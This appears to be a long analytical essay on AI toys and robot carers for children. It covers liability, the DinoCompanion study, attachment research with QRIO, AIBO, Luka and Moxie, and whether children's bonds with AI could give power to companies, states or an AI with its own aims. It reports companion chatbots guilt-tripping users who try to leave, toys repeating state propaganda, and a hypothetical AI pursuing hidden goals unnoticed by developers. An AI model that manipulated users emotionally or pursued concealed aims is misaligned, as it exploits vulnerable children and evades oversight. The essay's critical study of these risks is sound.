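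The most likely explanation is that some promises carry much more legal risk than others. A company that says its toy can mind a three-year-old could be sued if the child falls downstairs. It is much harder to sue a company because its robot turned out not to be a genuine friend. Companies therefore have a legal reason to avoid claims about supervision, but they remain fairly free to make claims that encourage attachment.

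Bryson also expected parents to be legally responsible unless the maker had made a manufacturing error. In Fast Company's *The dangers of AI-powered toys* (2025), Riefa, a legal expert, says the toy manufacturer would very likely be responsible, since AI companies' contracts probably protect those companies. If courts agree, and if they count emotional harm, makers may yet start to make more modest claims about their products.

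### What parents and children might gain

The most plausible benefit is probably relief for parents. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, point out that women do most of the world's childcare and that robots could give them time for work or study. This help would be most useful where other childcare is scarce. In Sweden 86% of children aged one to five attended nurseries in 2022, while in Italy about a third of children under three do. If exhaustion makes parents less responsive, a child could benefit from her mother's rest even if the robot didn't benefit the child directly.

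In a Common Sense Media survey, 70% of parents considering AI toys called learning very or extremely important. On its blog, Curio cites the developmental psychologist Fei Xu, who says that the kind of back-and-forth talk these toys offer supports early language. Curio acknowledges that it is unclear what happens when a toy, rather than a person, provides that talk. Common Sense Media found no evidence that the toys teach better than ordinary toys or parents do.

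The reviews of the Hello Kitty robot that Sharkey and Sharkey collected show how a child could learn words from a robot but talk less with a parent. One parent was pleased that a two-year-old was learning words in Japanese, German and French. Another reported that a boy had picked up the robot's accent and "hardly even talks to me at all". If that review was genuine, the boy may have been getting less practice in conversation than before.

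Children who get too little care from anyone have the most to gain from AI care. Petters and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Michael Rutter, who concluded from clinical research that children who lack the opportunity to form attachments are more likely to have psychiatric problems later. Children usually lack that opportunity because of early chronic illness, institutional care or repeated foster placements. Petters and colleagues thought nobody knew enough to say whether a bond with a robot would be better than no bond, or whether it would give a child enough of a foundation for later social learning.

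Torras (2010) notes in *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny* that robot nannies do not come and go as human ones do. That could matter to a girl in her fourth foster home if the robot moved with her, though it would comfort her less if the robot stopped talking because someone had not renewed the subscription.

The closest evidence comes from Harlow's baby monkeys, which explored strange rooms and toys when their cloth mothers were present and cowered in a corner when the mothers were absent. The bond therefore helped them, despite their later social problems. Babies developed more normally when researchers hung the cloth mother from the ceiling, so that they had to work to hug it as it swung. Monkeys raised with dogs did better still. By analogy, a child with nobody would probably be better off with a responsive robot than without one, though she might still miss much of what she needed to learn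 from people. But few children have nobody, and for a neglected child the usual alternative to a robot should be better support for a human carer.

Belpaeme and Morse (2010), in *Time will tell why it is too early to worry*, were more enthusiastic. They argued that carers give children false beliefs all the time, so a child's mistaken ideas about a robot are nothing special, and that societies already delegate childcare to schools and others. But schools consist largely of people, which weakens the argument about delegation. The Sharkeys cite a study in which preschoolers with attentive childminders were no more stressed than children at home. This suggests that children can do well with several carers, but it is little evidence on whether one of them can be a machine.

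### DinoCompanion

Researchers have since tried to build attachment theory into a robot. *DINOCOMPANION* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D-printed dinosaur with a camera, a speaker and touch sensors. It runs a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned using data from 128 pairs of carers and children aged two to ten, recorded in homes, laboratories and childcare settings.

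Annotators scored possible replies from 1 to 7 for preference and from 0 to 4 for risk. Training then favours replies with a high value of

preference − λ₀(1 + u) × risk

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ₀ sets how much risk counts (it starts at 0.45). Suppose a lively reply scores 6 for preference and 2 for risk, and a duller one scores 5 and 0. When u is 0, the lively reply is worth 6 − 0.9 = 5.1 and beats the dull one. When u is 1, it is worth 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 and loses. The model therefore becomes more cautious when it is unsure. A further term stops training from pulling the model too far from its starting point, and at the end a filter replaces replies above a risk threshold with a refusal.

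Wang and colleagues tested the result on a benchmark of 47,382 clips covering ten skills. Fifteen child-development experts answered a sample of 500 tasks for comparison. The scores below are percentages.

| Skill | DinoCompanion | Its base model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.15 | 41.42 | 53.43 | 72.3 |
| Secure base | 72.99 | 60.31 | 75.30 | 78.4 |
| Detecting attachment risk | 69.73 | 77.95 | 86.52 | not given |
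| Responding to emotion | 37.58 | 29.81 | 61.24 | not given |
| Memory | 45.79 | 34.29 | 38.55 | not given |

DinoCompanion had the highest average score of any model, mainly because it scored well on memory, consistency and adapting to the child. Gemini, a general model that newer ones have since overtaken, was better as a secure base and much better at responding to emotion and detecting risk. The special training also made DinoCompanion worse at detecting risk than the model it started from. When the researchers removed the risk penalty, the average rose to 60.42 but risk detection fell sharply, so a robot can have a higher average and be less safe.

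The test may also not have been fully independent. Wang and colleagues describe both the training data and the benchmark as coming from 128 pairs of carers and children. If these were the same families, the scores may partly reflect training on their data.

Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that the robot made a child secure, because the benchmark tests responses to short recorded scenes, while security comes from months of experience with a particular carer. A father could score very well on a written test of sensitivity and never be at home. Wang and colleagues do not report measuring whether children who used the robot became more or less secure with it or with their parents.

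The design also departs from the nurse's role. None of the robot's ten skills is fetching a parent when a child is frightened. But if a parent discourages a child, for example by telling her that she is doing a puzzle wrong, the robot can flag the remark as a risk to her. Wang and colleagues also want children to use the robot with "strong stickiness", which is a strange aim if children are supposed to stay attached to people.

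### How limited help might grow

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), replying to commentators in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, objected to the nurse comparison mainly because the nurse's duties would expand, which they called "mission creep". A robot might begin by reading out recipes in the kitchen and, after a few upgrades and as trust grew, end up minding the children, without any single step looking like handing over a child. The Sharkeys drew on another commentator, Whitby, who described parents who start with good intentions and strict limits but let the limits slip under the pressure of long working hours.

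The Sharkeys accepted Bryson's point that makers would avoid open claims about childcare, but it did not reassure them. It reminded them of a San Francisco shop in the 1980s that sold marijuana pipes under a sign saying they were only for tobacco.

Avatar Mind's pitch for the hours after school suggests that they were right that parents would be tempted to leave children with robots. Governments might be tempted too. Evers and Farisco can imagine a state replacing good nurseries with home robots because the robots are cheaper. There is no documented case of a child whose main carer is a machine, but this is only mildly reassuring, since until recently the machines were too limited to tempt many parents.

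The best answer to the Sharkeys is that long hours and scarce childcare put pressure on parents, and would do so even if nobody sold robots. Tired parents without a robot might well use a television instead. Cheap, good nurseries would reduce the pressure more directly. Evers and Farisco also suggest judging robot care by its type, context and extent, which would at least help parents notice when a robot's role grows, for example from singing one lullaby to handling every bedtime.

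Which tasks a robot does more of also matters. If it always called an adult when a child was hurt or frightened, people would still do the comforting even if the robot spent more hours with the child. The toys on sale do not do this reliably. When Common Sense Media's testers mentioned being hurt or scared, the toys sometimes suggested talking to a trusted adult and sometimes carried on as though it were a game.

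## The case that a child's love for an AI gives power to whoever controls it

A toy that comforted a frightened child well every time would answer most of the complaints about Gabbo and Miko 3. Some people would find it more worrying than either, because the child might love it and somebody else could change what it said overnight. In steps, the argument is:

1. A machine that always responds may draw a child's attachment away from parents who are often busy.
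2. Children believe and follow those they are attached to.
3. Early trust shapes what a child later wants and how readily she defers.
4. One company or model can hold this place for millions of children at once.
5. Nobody forces families into any of this, so nobody resists.

If all five premises are true, whoever controls the AI gains power over a generation, although nobody ever decided to hand that power over.

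No author seems to have published the whole argument. The philosopher Petr Jedlička comes closest in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He expects AI systems to enter family life and upbringing unless governments severely restrict them, and he thinks children and other vulnerable users may form lasting bonds with machines that always respond. Some may grow up preferring AI companions to people. As adults they could side with what he calls "AI-loyalists", a political bloc that would also include people whose jobs depend on AI. He says companies will probably tune the machines' personalities for profit, but he does not describe anyone using the bonds to steer the children. He mainly argues that many other people would fight back, which counts against premise 5.

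In *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, Zak Stein (2024) imagines a lifelike robot that serves as nanny and tutor to children who prefer it to any person. He fears that the first generation "raised" mainly by machines would never learn from older people how to hold one another responsible for what they say and do, and so could not take over the work of keeping a civilisation going. That would be a disaster even if nobody controlled the robots and everything they told the children was true.

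In *Is AI coming for your kids?*, the blogger Instapundit suspects that a "global ruling class" wants everyone to have lovable AI buddies that operate within hidden limits. The post cites the millions of children who doted on virtual pets like Neopets and Tamagotchis as a reason to think people would become attached.

### Where the premises come from

In his April 2026 TED talk *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt states the boldest version of premise 1. He says that a child's attachment system looks for whoever responds to her. If a chatbot in a teddy bear always responds and her parents often don't, the system "may well imprint or focus on the chatbot", at the expense of her relationship with her parents. Haidt offers this as a warning and cites no study.

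Bryson raised a similar caveat about predictable machines in 2010. She thought children would sense that a robot was more predictable than a person, even if designers made its moods a little erratic. Some children would prefer the robot for that reason, as some now prefer animals or books, and might bond less well with their parents and friends. The preference could last for life. Bryson suggested studying people who would rather play online games against a computer than against other people. She added that even if such people were more introverted, this would not show that the machine had harmed them, since it might be giving them stability and a sense of their own worth.

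Haidt and Bryson disagree about which children are at risk. If Haidt is right, they are the children whose parents seldom respond, and more attentive parents would solve the problem. But children with devoted parents could still gradually turn to the AI if Bryson is right, because even devoted parents are unpredictable.

The argument could still hold without premise 1, although it would be weaker. A girl can be more attached to her father than to her toy and still believe what the toy tells her about dinosaurs, God or Taiwan. Her father matters to the argument mainly because he is the person most likely to contradict the toy, so if she stops going to him, she hears it contradicted less often. Studies of displacement could test whether children with AI toys do go to their parents less.

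Few writers defend premise 2 directly, perhaps because it seems obvious. Stein comes closest, arguing that children learn how to live with others from people whose moral and intellectual authority they recognise. He thinks that as machines get better at imitating people, adults will grant them more of that authority, possibly including legal guardianship. But a child can accept something as an authority, such as a dictionary, without loving it.

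*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. It rates how far the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements and actions, and separately rates the user's attachment, which could amplify the distortion. "Mild" attachment means pleasant routines with the AI and a sense of self-worth that doesn't depend on it. "Severe" attachment covers users who say things like "I don't know who I am without you." On this scheme, a user could be very fond of a chatbot and still make up her own mind. Experiments on selective trust, which study whom children choose to believe, could test whether young children can do the same.

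Torras put the worry behind premise 3 into a novel, *The Sentimental Mutation*. One character complains that entertaining robots take away their users' brains, and that efficient ones spoil people by doing everything for them, even making their decisions. Another answers that robots can be stimulating and make people more creative. Torras seems to sympathize somewhat with both views. She expected robots to bring up future generations "to some extent", and thought the children would develop some capacities at the expense of others.

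*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of "human enfeeblement", in which people gradually lose the knowledge and skill to run their own civilisation as machines take over more work. Rousse thinks people could also lose the capacity to care about things, which depends on a set of skills that need practice, such as putting a vague unease into words.

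Suppose a boy comes home from nursery upset about a game. His mother asks what happened, and after several false starts he works out that he didn't mind losing. He minded that his friend had picked someone else. A machine might have guessed this at once and told him so, kindly and correctly, but he would have had less practice in finding out what mattered to him. (Rousse writes about people in general, and the boy is invented.)

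Premise 3 combines two claims, that early reliance on a machine weakens a child's judgement and that it steers what the child wants. The first could be true without the second. The boy might grow up with a poor grasp of what he wants but no inclination to want what the machine suggests. A controller who hoped to use the bond would need both claims to be true.

Premise 4 depends partly on an AI system being able to reach far more children than any nanny could. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives over 660 million users for the companion chatbot XiaoIce and 28 million active users for Character.AI. Łukasz Kamieński reports in The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* that companies sold about 42 million AI companion toys in a single year. These figures show that a system could reach millions of people, but not that any one system already holds a caregiver's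 place in millions of childhoods, because the chatbot figures do not show how many users are small children and the toys came from many makers.

An owner can also change the system for everyone at once. Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic roleplay feature. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The later posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion's personality altogether. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they used, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. These users had become attached to something a company could change without asking them, though they were not young children.

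Premise 5 is true only in the narrow sense that no one orders parents to use AI. Brian Christian (2025) writes that demographic change is causing a severe shortage of carers, which political leaders think human workers cannot fill, just as AI that might fill it is coming within reach. Axios points out that parents who work several jobs, or who lack child care, time or money, can't always offer a childhood without AI. If a mother on night shifts buys a talking bear because her son would otherwise have nobody to talk to, it is odd to say she chose freely.

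### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small transfers of roles to AI, without anyone seizing power or any machine rebelling. This could happen as each firm, government and individual does what seems sensible at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence may matter more. A government needs taxes, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep enough of the population healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders.

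Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less answerable to them. If AI did most of the work and, in effect, generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could also become less answerable, and elections might continue but matter less and less.

Competition would make this hard to stop, since a firm or state that kept people in charge could lose to rivals that did not. Problems in one part of society would also spread to others. Companies that had replaced their workers could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. A government that taxed those profits and distributed the money would make its citizens dependent on it just when it needed them less.

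Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They also argue that people have good reasons to accept AI companionship, because few can get unlimited affection and patience from others, and AI can be made to supply both.

Kulveit and colleagues say that states have paid for public education partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They do not discuss child care, but their reasoning extends to it. If AI did the work and the fighting, a finance ministry would have less reason to pay for raising capable people, and it might see a cheap robot that kept children content as good value.

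Institutions also depend on childcare because their members grow old and die. An army or a church can't raise its own replacements from birth, so it relies on many parents, grandparents and nursery workers, who add their own opinions. A dictator can rewrite the history textbooks, but a grandmother can still tell a child at bedtime what the police did to her brother. The dictator has to persuade her, frighten her or put up with her, but he could bypass her if an AI he controlled put the child to bed instead.

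No historical case supports this extension of the theory. It also requires machines to do most of the child-rearing, and even then a grandmother who visits weekly can tell the child a lot.

### A firm, a state or the AI itself

In this argument, power goes to "whoever controls" the bond, but a company, a government and an AI with its own aims would want different things from it, and some would need much more from it than others.

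A firm seeking revenue needs the least from the child. She has to keep using the product and her parents have to keep paying, but she doesn't have to hold any particular opinion. Common Sense Media concludes that AI toys already create emotional attachment by design. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics made people in a general-population sample stay longer.

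De Freitas attributes this to the caregiving system, a second system that attachment researchers describe, which moves people to look after someone who seems distressed. A user who says goodbye to a pleading companion gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need her. The evidence does not come from young children, but the five- and six-year-olds who put Gremmy to bed seem like easy targets. The Miko toy's "please don't go!" is the same kind of appeal.

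This gives a firm power over a child's time and her parents' money, which is much less than power over a generation. It could become political power if lawmakers tried to restrict the product and its users defended it, as Jedlička's loyalists might.

A state seeking loyalty needs children to form particular beliefs and keep them as adults. It also needs many years of control over what the machines say. China already has some of that control through binding rules on what generative AI may produce. Kamieński writes that Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat, insisted that Taiwan was part of China and responded angrily when asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti* cites an NBC News test in which a cheap plush toy repeatedly lowered its voice to say much the same about Taiwan.

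According to the China Media Project's *I think Xi Jinping is autocratic and self-serving*, testers of a Talking Tom toy repeatedly told it things such as "I think Xi Jinping is autocratic", apparently to check that it would respond safely. The toy's replies varied, and it sometimes scolded the testers in stiff Party language.

This looks more like fear of censors than a plan to win children's affection. Officials who wanted a child's loyalty would do better with a toy that treated her warmly for years and mentioned Taiwan only occasionally. But the examples show that a government's rules can affect a toy in another country. Another Chinese company, FoloToy, offers to make its devices speak in the parents' voices, and Kamieński finds the thought of propaganda in those voices especially unsettling. Such propaganda could draw on a child's existing trust in her mother, so the state would not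 need the child to become attached to a machine.

An AI with aims of its own would have to meet the most conditions. Its aims would have to survive updates and be shared by the copies in different homes, and it would have to pursue them without its developers noticing. It would also have to wait ten or fifteen years for five-year-olds to gain any influence. A system capable of all this would probably have faster ways to gain power, so it seems the least likely of the three to rely on children's attachment.

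The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more worried. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), an account of his session at Davos, he compares AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a British king invited to fight his enemies and who then took over the country. He also warns that AIs may be loyal to foreign companies or governments, and he calls raising children who interact mostly with AI from "day zero" the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history. He touches on all three controllers, but the mercenary story is about rulers who hire dangerous help and doesn't depend on children loving AI.

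A powerful AI could also weaken people while trying to help them. According to Rousse, Christian expects AI to eventually become more capable than humans and act as humanity's caretaker. If it simply gave people what they asked for, it could spoil them and make them passive.

It is also possible that nobody would be in control. If the toys that made children most dependent sold best, makers would copy them, and a generation could grow up dependent on machines without any executive or official planning it. That would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account better than a deliberate scheme would, but nobody in particular would gain power from the loss of human agency.

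### Objections

Parents already have enormous power over what their children believe and want. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a writer who says that such power would seem "unspeakably tyrannical in any other context". If parents' power is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a machine's influence should be worse.

One reply is that parents disagree with one another. If a father teaches his daughter nonsense about vaccines, he misleads one family, and her teacher or a friend's mother may correct her. The same nonsense in a widely used model would reach her friends too. Parents also usually want their children to manage without them one day. Rousse cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good carer supports the child's developing agency rather than aiming at a fixed result. But a firm that depends on subscriptions has a reason to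 want the child to keep needing it.

These are differences of degree. State schools already teach millions of children the same curriculum, some parents never want their children to become independent, and a company could sell a toy that taught children to stop needing it. How far the comparison with parents holds depends on when shaping a child's wants takes away her agency.

Competition between products is a more practical check. If one toy flatters a child or preaches at her, her parents can buy another, and a dozen toys with different characters would not all influence a generation in the same way. But *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes that knowing about alternatives does not stop someone becoming attached to a particular system. A child may feel that switching brands is like losing a friend. Different toys may also run on the same model or be subject to the same government's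 rules. Competition is probably good protection against one firm's opinions, but it is poor protection against the methods firms use to keep users, because a company that stopped guilt-tripping children at bedtime might lose them to one that hadn't.

Children also outgrow toys. Millions loved their Tamagotchis in the late 1990s, and they do not appear to have grown up loyal to the manufacturer. But Torras points out that children nurtured their Tamagotchis, whereas a robot nanny nurtures the child, and she thought being nurtured might have stronger consequences.

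Stein gives a different reply in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*. He says that a teddy bear helps a child learn to soothe herself while her mother is away, and that a healthy child asked to choose between the two will pick her mother every time. An AI companion adapts to the child and does the soothing for her, so she may never need to learn to soothe herself. The same companion could also move from an AI teddy bear to her phone when she turns eleven and keep its memories of her. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about products that have not been around long enough for any child to grow up with one.

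Finally, people may well resist. Jedlička argues that theories of gradual disempowerment treat the public as passive, although disruptive technologies have often provoked organised revolt, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. He also cites reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel a freedom is threatened are driven to regain it. A teenager whose AI carer watched her and told her what to do might rebel against it, much as teenagers rebel against parents.

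Haidt's own campaign is evidence for Jedlička's view. Haidt reports that mothers organised first, that schools around the world are removing phones, and that more than a dozen countries have committed to following Australia in raising the minimum age for social media to 16. People do resist technologies that nobody forced on them, particularly when children are involved, so Premise 5 is too strong as it stands.

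The social media example also shows how late resistance can come. By Haidt's account, teenagers' social lives moved onto their phones in the early 2010s, and Australia's age limit followed more than a decade later. The parents who organised could remember a childhood without smartphones. Parents who grew up with AI carers would have no such memory to compare with their children's lives, and some might be fond of the machines.

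## Do children form true attachments to machines?

The fear that a child will follow a machine she loves assumes that she can become attached to one. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave the first strong reason to think that an infant could become attached to something lifeless. In the late 1950s he took rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each of them two substitutes, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Half of the monkeys got their milk from a bottle on the wire figure and half from one on the cloth figure. Both groups soon spent most of the day on the cloth figure, often more than fifteen hours, and at most an hour or two on the wire one. This contradicted many psychologists' belief at the time that babies come to love whoever feeds them. When Harlow put a toy bear that beat a drum into the cage, the monkeys fled to the cloth figure and clung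 to it, and after a while they turned to look at the bear.

One of Harlow's monkeys was born before its cloth mother's face was ready, so it lived for six months with a figure whose head was a plain wooden ball. Harlow then offered it two figures with painted faces, and it turned both heads around so that it saw only the blank backs. It evidently wanted the mother it knew, though another figure with a blank head might have satisfied it too.

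As adults, many monkeys raised this way rocked, bit themselves and could not mate, and some of the females who became mothers ignored or attacked their babies. But they had also grown up without other monkeys. Harlow later found that babies with cloth mothers developed much more normally if they played with other young monkeys for about twenty minutes a day.

In the early 1960s, Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson followed 60 babies in Glasgow to learn what draws human babies to particular people. They visited every four weeks during the first year and again at 18 months, and asked the mothers which people's departures made their babies protest. For 39% of the babies, the main attachment was to someone other than the person who usually fed, bathed and changed them. How readily someone responded to the baby's crying and how much they played with the baby seemed to matter more.

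A toy company can make a machine that is soft and answers quickly. Khan and Blagrove add that researchers have already applied the tests for attachment well beyond mothers and babies. Pets can serve people as a safe haven and a secure base, and one group of psychologists has argued that believers' relationships with God meet each criterion for attachment. A four-year-old may think her bear hears her, just as believers think God hears them. Nothing in attachment theory rules out machines, so the answer depends on how children behave with them.

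### Four questions about a bond

The procedure that Khan and Blagrove propose for settling such cases has four questions, put here in terms of a child:

1. **Is there a tie?** The child's interest outlasts the few weeks of novelty, she seeks the machine out of her own accord, a real interruption upsets her, and the machine matters to her.
2. **Is it selective?** Offered her own machine and another of the same model, she chooses her own.
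3. **What does the machine regulate?** Her body responds to its presence. For example, her heart rate rises less under stress when it is there.
4. **Does she use it for security?** She goes to it when she is frightened or hurt, or explores more boldly when it is available.

A relationship counts as an attachment if the answers to the questions about the tie, selectivity and security are all yes. If the answers on the tie, selectivity and regulation are yes, it is an "affective social bond", in which one particular partner steadies a person's emotions and body. Among weaker results, a tie with nothing else established is an "affectional tie", a tie that is also selective is an "affiliative preference", and calming that any similar machine could provide is "non-specific regulation". For any question without a yes, researchers also have to report whether the answer was no or they never tested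 it.

Other researchers prefer a single scale running from weak attachment to strong. Khan and Blagrove object that a person can show one component of attachment without the others. Some bomb-disposal operators, for instance, name their robots and turn down an identical replacement so that their own can be repaired. Their tie to the robot is selective, but that doesn't mean they go to it for comfort, and growing fonder of it would not by itself make the tie an attachment.

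Selectivity is harder to define for machines than for people, because a mother's memories stay with her body, while a company can copy a toy's memories of a child into another toy. Khan and Blagrove expect a child with a selective bond to prefer the original machine even after such a transfer. That seems too strict. A girl who happily accepted a new bear because it remembered her would still be attached to one particular character, and the Replika users who mourned a changed personality had not lost any hardware. Attachment to a character would also be more troubling for anyone worried about who controls the bond, since the company could move the character wherever it liked.

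### QRIO, AIBO, Luka and Moxie

In 2005, QRIO, a humanoid Sony prototype just under two feet tall, spent five months visiting a classroom of toddlers aged 18 to 24 months at the University of California, San Diego. It came for 45 sessions of about 50 minutes each, and the children could leave for other play areas whenever they liked. A human operator sent the robot a simple instruction about every two minutes, mainly to vary its idle behavior and keep it from bumping into things.

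In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) had students watch film of 15 sessions and turn a dial to rate how well the children and the robot, QRIO, were getting on. The ratings rose over the first 27 sessions, helped by a change in the eleventh, when QRIO began to giggle as soon as a child touched its head. They fell sharply over the next 15 sessions, when the researchers made the robot predictable. In six of these, it danced to the same song twenty times in a row. The ratings recovered in the last three sessions, after the researchers restored its full range of behaviour. Bryson had guessed that some children would prefer robots because they are predictable. These toddlers liked the robot to respond to them reliably, but they lost interest when it repeated itself.

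By the end the children touched QRIO much as they touched each other, mostly on the hands and arms. They were rough with a similar-looking toy robot but never with QRIO, and they ignored a teddy bear of a kind that children their age had often hugged. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that long-term bonding had taken place. Khan and Blagrove find no relationship that could be classified, because nobody assessed whether the toddlers were distressed when QRIO was away or how much it mattered to them.

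Every session ended with a small separation, when QRIO's battery ran low and it lay down. Tanaka and colleagues describe children putting a blanket over it at those moments and saying "night-night", which looks more like playing parent than protesting. In the early weeks some children cried when it fell over, and later they helped it up. They seem to have treated it as a classmate or a baby. Nothing in the results suggests that they went to it for protection.

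The experiment that the Sharkeys used in their case against robot nannies made a cleaner comparison, between the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog, but gave children far less time with them. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave each of 80 children, aged from nearly three to just over six, one session of about 45 minutes with both dogs. The children showed the two about equal affection (294 acts towards AIBO and 310 towards the stuffed dog). They tried to get a response from AIBO nearly 700 times and from the stuffed dog 180 times. For instance, they put a ball in front of AIBO and told it to kick. They flinched from AIBO or were wary of it 143 times, but reacted this way to the stuffed dog only once.

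An interviewer asked half of the children whether they would want to spend time with AIBO, the robot dog, if they were sad. This was the closest the study came to asking about a safe haven. In the group of questions that included it, 82% of answers about the stuffed dog were favourable, compared with 76% for AIBO. A cheerful child's answer is also a poor guide to what she does when she is sad.

In 2021, twenty Toronto-area families with children aged three to six took part in a six-month study of Luka, a tabletop robot that reads picture books aloud. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, went back to 19 of the families four years later. Eighteen still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its books. Eight children described it as something like a friend or a family member, and a nine-year-old called it "kind of like my little brother". When another boy's robot ran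 out of power, he cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" and calmed down only when it restarted. An eight-year-old girl who was anxious about the dark took hers to her room to tell her a story or play soft music, because it felt as if someone was there.

Khan and Blagrove call these affectional ties. They consider distress at separation untested because nothing had interrupted the children's contact with the robot. The flat battery surely did interrupt it briefly, although the boy's words suggest guilt as much as loss. The girl who was anxious about the dark is the best sign in any of these studies that a child used the robot as a safe haven, but a radio might have comforted her just as well, and it is unknown whether she would have chosen the robot over her mother. In another family, a girl cheered up on bad days when Luka spoke to her, but a parent was typing the robot's words into an app.

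Keeping the robot is weaker evidence of attachment than it seems. Families used it much less after the first year, and many kept it as a memento of learning to read, or because it played music or amused a younger child. They had also bought it themselves, so they probably liked robots more than most families do. Zhao and McEwen write that in ten families it seemed to have become a "transitional object or attachment figure", but the two are different. A transitional object, such as a blanket, comforts a child while she learns to manage without her mother, and she generally outgrows it. Luka's move to the bookshelf fits a transitional object better than an attachment figure.

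Embodied launched Moxie, a $799 robot, in 2020 and, according to Gizmodo, marketed it to children aged five to ten as a trusted companion for talking about their interests and emotions. In December 2024 the company ran short of money and told owners that the robot, which depended on online services, would probably stop working for good within days. The news site Aftermath reported that Embodied offered no refunds but included a letter to help parents break the news. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes social media filling with videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed the company's messages and owners' online reactions, and concluded that the emotional and technical work of the shutdown had fallen to parents.

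The children cried over a real and imminent loss, which neither the QRIO nor the AIBO study involved. The videos can't show how common such distress was, because few parents would post one of a child who wasn't upset. The children saying goodbye still had a working robot, so they were dreading a loss that an adult had just described to them. Some owners asked Moxie what was going to happen. Attached children do take their fears to their attachment figure, but a child with the robot in front of her and a camera running would be quite likely to ask it even if she weren't attached.

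None of these cases tested how a frightened child behaves near a robot. Khan and Blagrove identify one experiment that came close, by Nozawa and colleagues in 2026. After families had a robot at home for a week, the researchers staged a separation and reunion there while recording heart activity. Children touched the robot more during the separation, which is consistent with using it as a safe haven. But a week is short, and without a second robot for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the children wanted this particular robot or would have held on to anything within reach.

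In the table, the verdicts on QRIO, Luka and the separation experiment come from Khan and Blagrove, and the other two apply their rules.

| Case | Lasting tie | Selective | Regulates the body | Used for security | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRIO | Lasted five months; distress at separation not assessed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No relationship to classify |
| AIBO | Not tested (one session) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No relationship to classify |
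| Luka | Met in part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; one suggestive case | Affectional tie |
| Moxie | Distress seen; the rest not recorded | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Affectional tie at most |
| Separation experiment | Not tested (one week) | Not tested | Met, but perhaps by any robot | Sought during separation; no second robot | Non-specific regulation |

The table includes no test that the children failed. Nobody has shown that children cannot become attached to a machine, mostly because hardly anyone has studied the question. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a 2024 review, found 29 studies of babies and toddlers with robots, and only one observed the children over a long period. Even among adults, Khan and Blagrove found no human-robot pair for which researchers had established both selectivity and regulation. Their one explicit case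 of selectivity comes from owners of AIBO robot dogs, who paid an outside firm to keep their own dogs running after Sony stopped supporting them.

It is uncertain whether robots calm children. Kitt, Crossman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 70 children aged seven to ten to take a standard stress test with or without a robot present. They expected the robot to reduce the stress that the children reported, but found no such effect. *Tactile regulation with pocket-sized robots* (2026) reports that children who held a small robot in a pocket had a lower heart rate and moved less than when the same robot gave no touch sensations. The touch was probably what calmed them, and another copy of the robot would presumably have worked too, so the result does not show that the children were attached to the robot.

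In the longer studies, the clearest pattern is that children look after the machines. The toddlers put QRIO to bed and helped it up. Luka's families kept it charged, and one eight-year-old said she was now the teacher and Luka her student. As with the toy Gremmy, this is caregiving rather than attachment. But QRIO could only dance and giggle, and Luka mostly read books, so children had little reason to expect protection from either. These studies are therefore a poor guide to what a child might feel for a machine that asked what was wrong and remembered the answer.

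### The dispute over AI companions

De Freitas thinks AI companions have already become attachment figures for their users. He finds all four usual marks of attachment: keeping close, distress at separation, safe haven and secure base. His evidence of closeness includes interviews with 14 Replika users, who used the app daily, and some of whom left it open while they worked. He also cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. His main evidence of separation distress is users' grief after Replika's personality was altered. His case for the safe haven rests partly on experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger.

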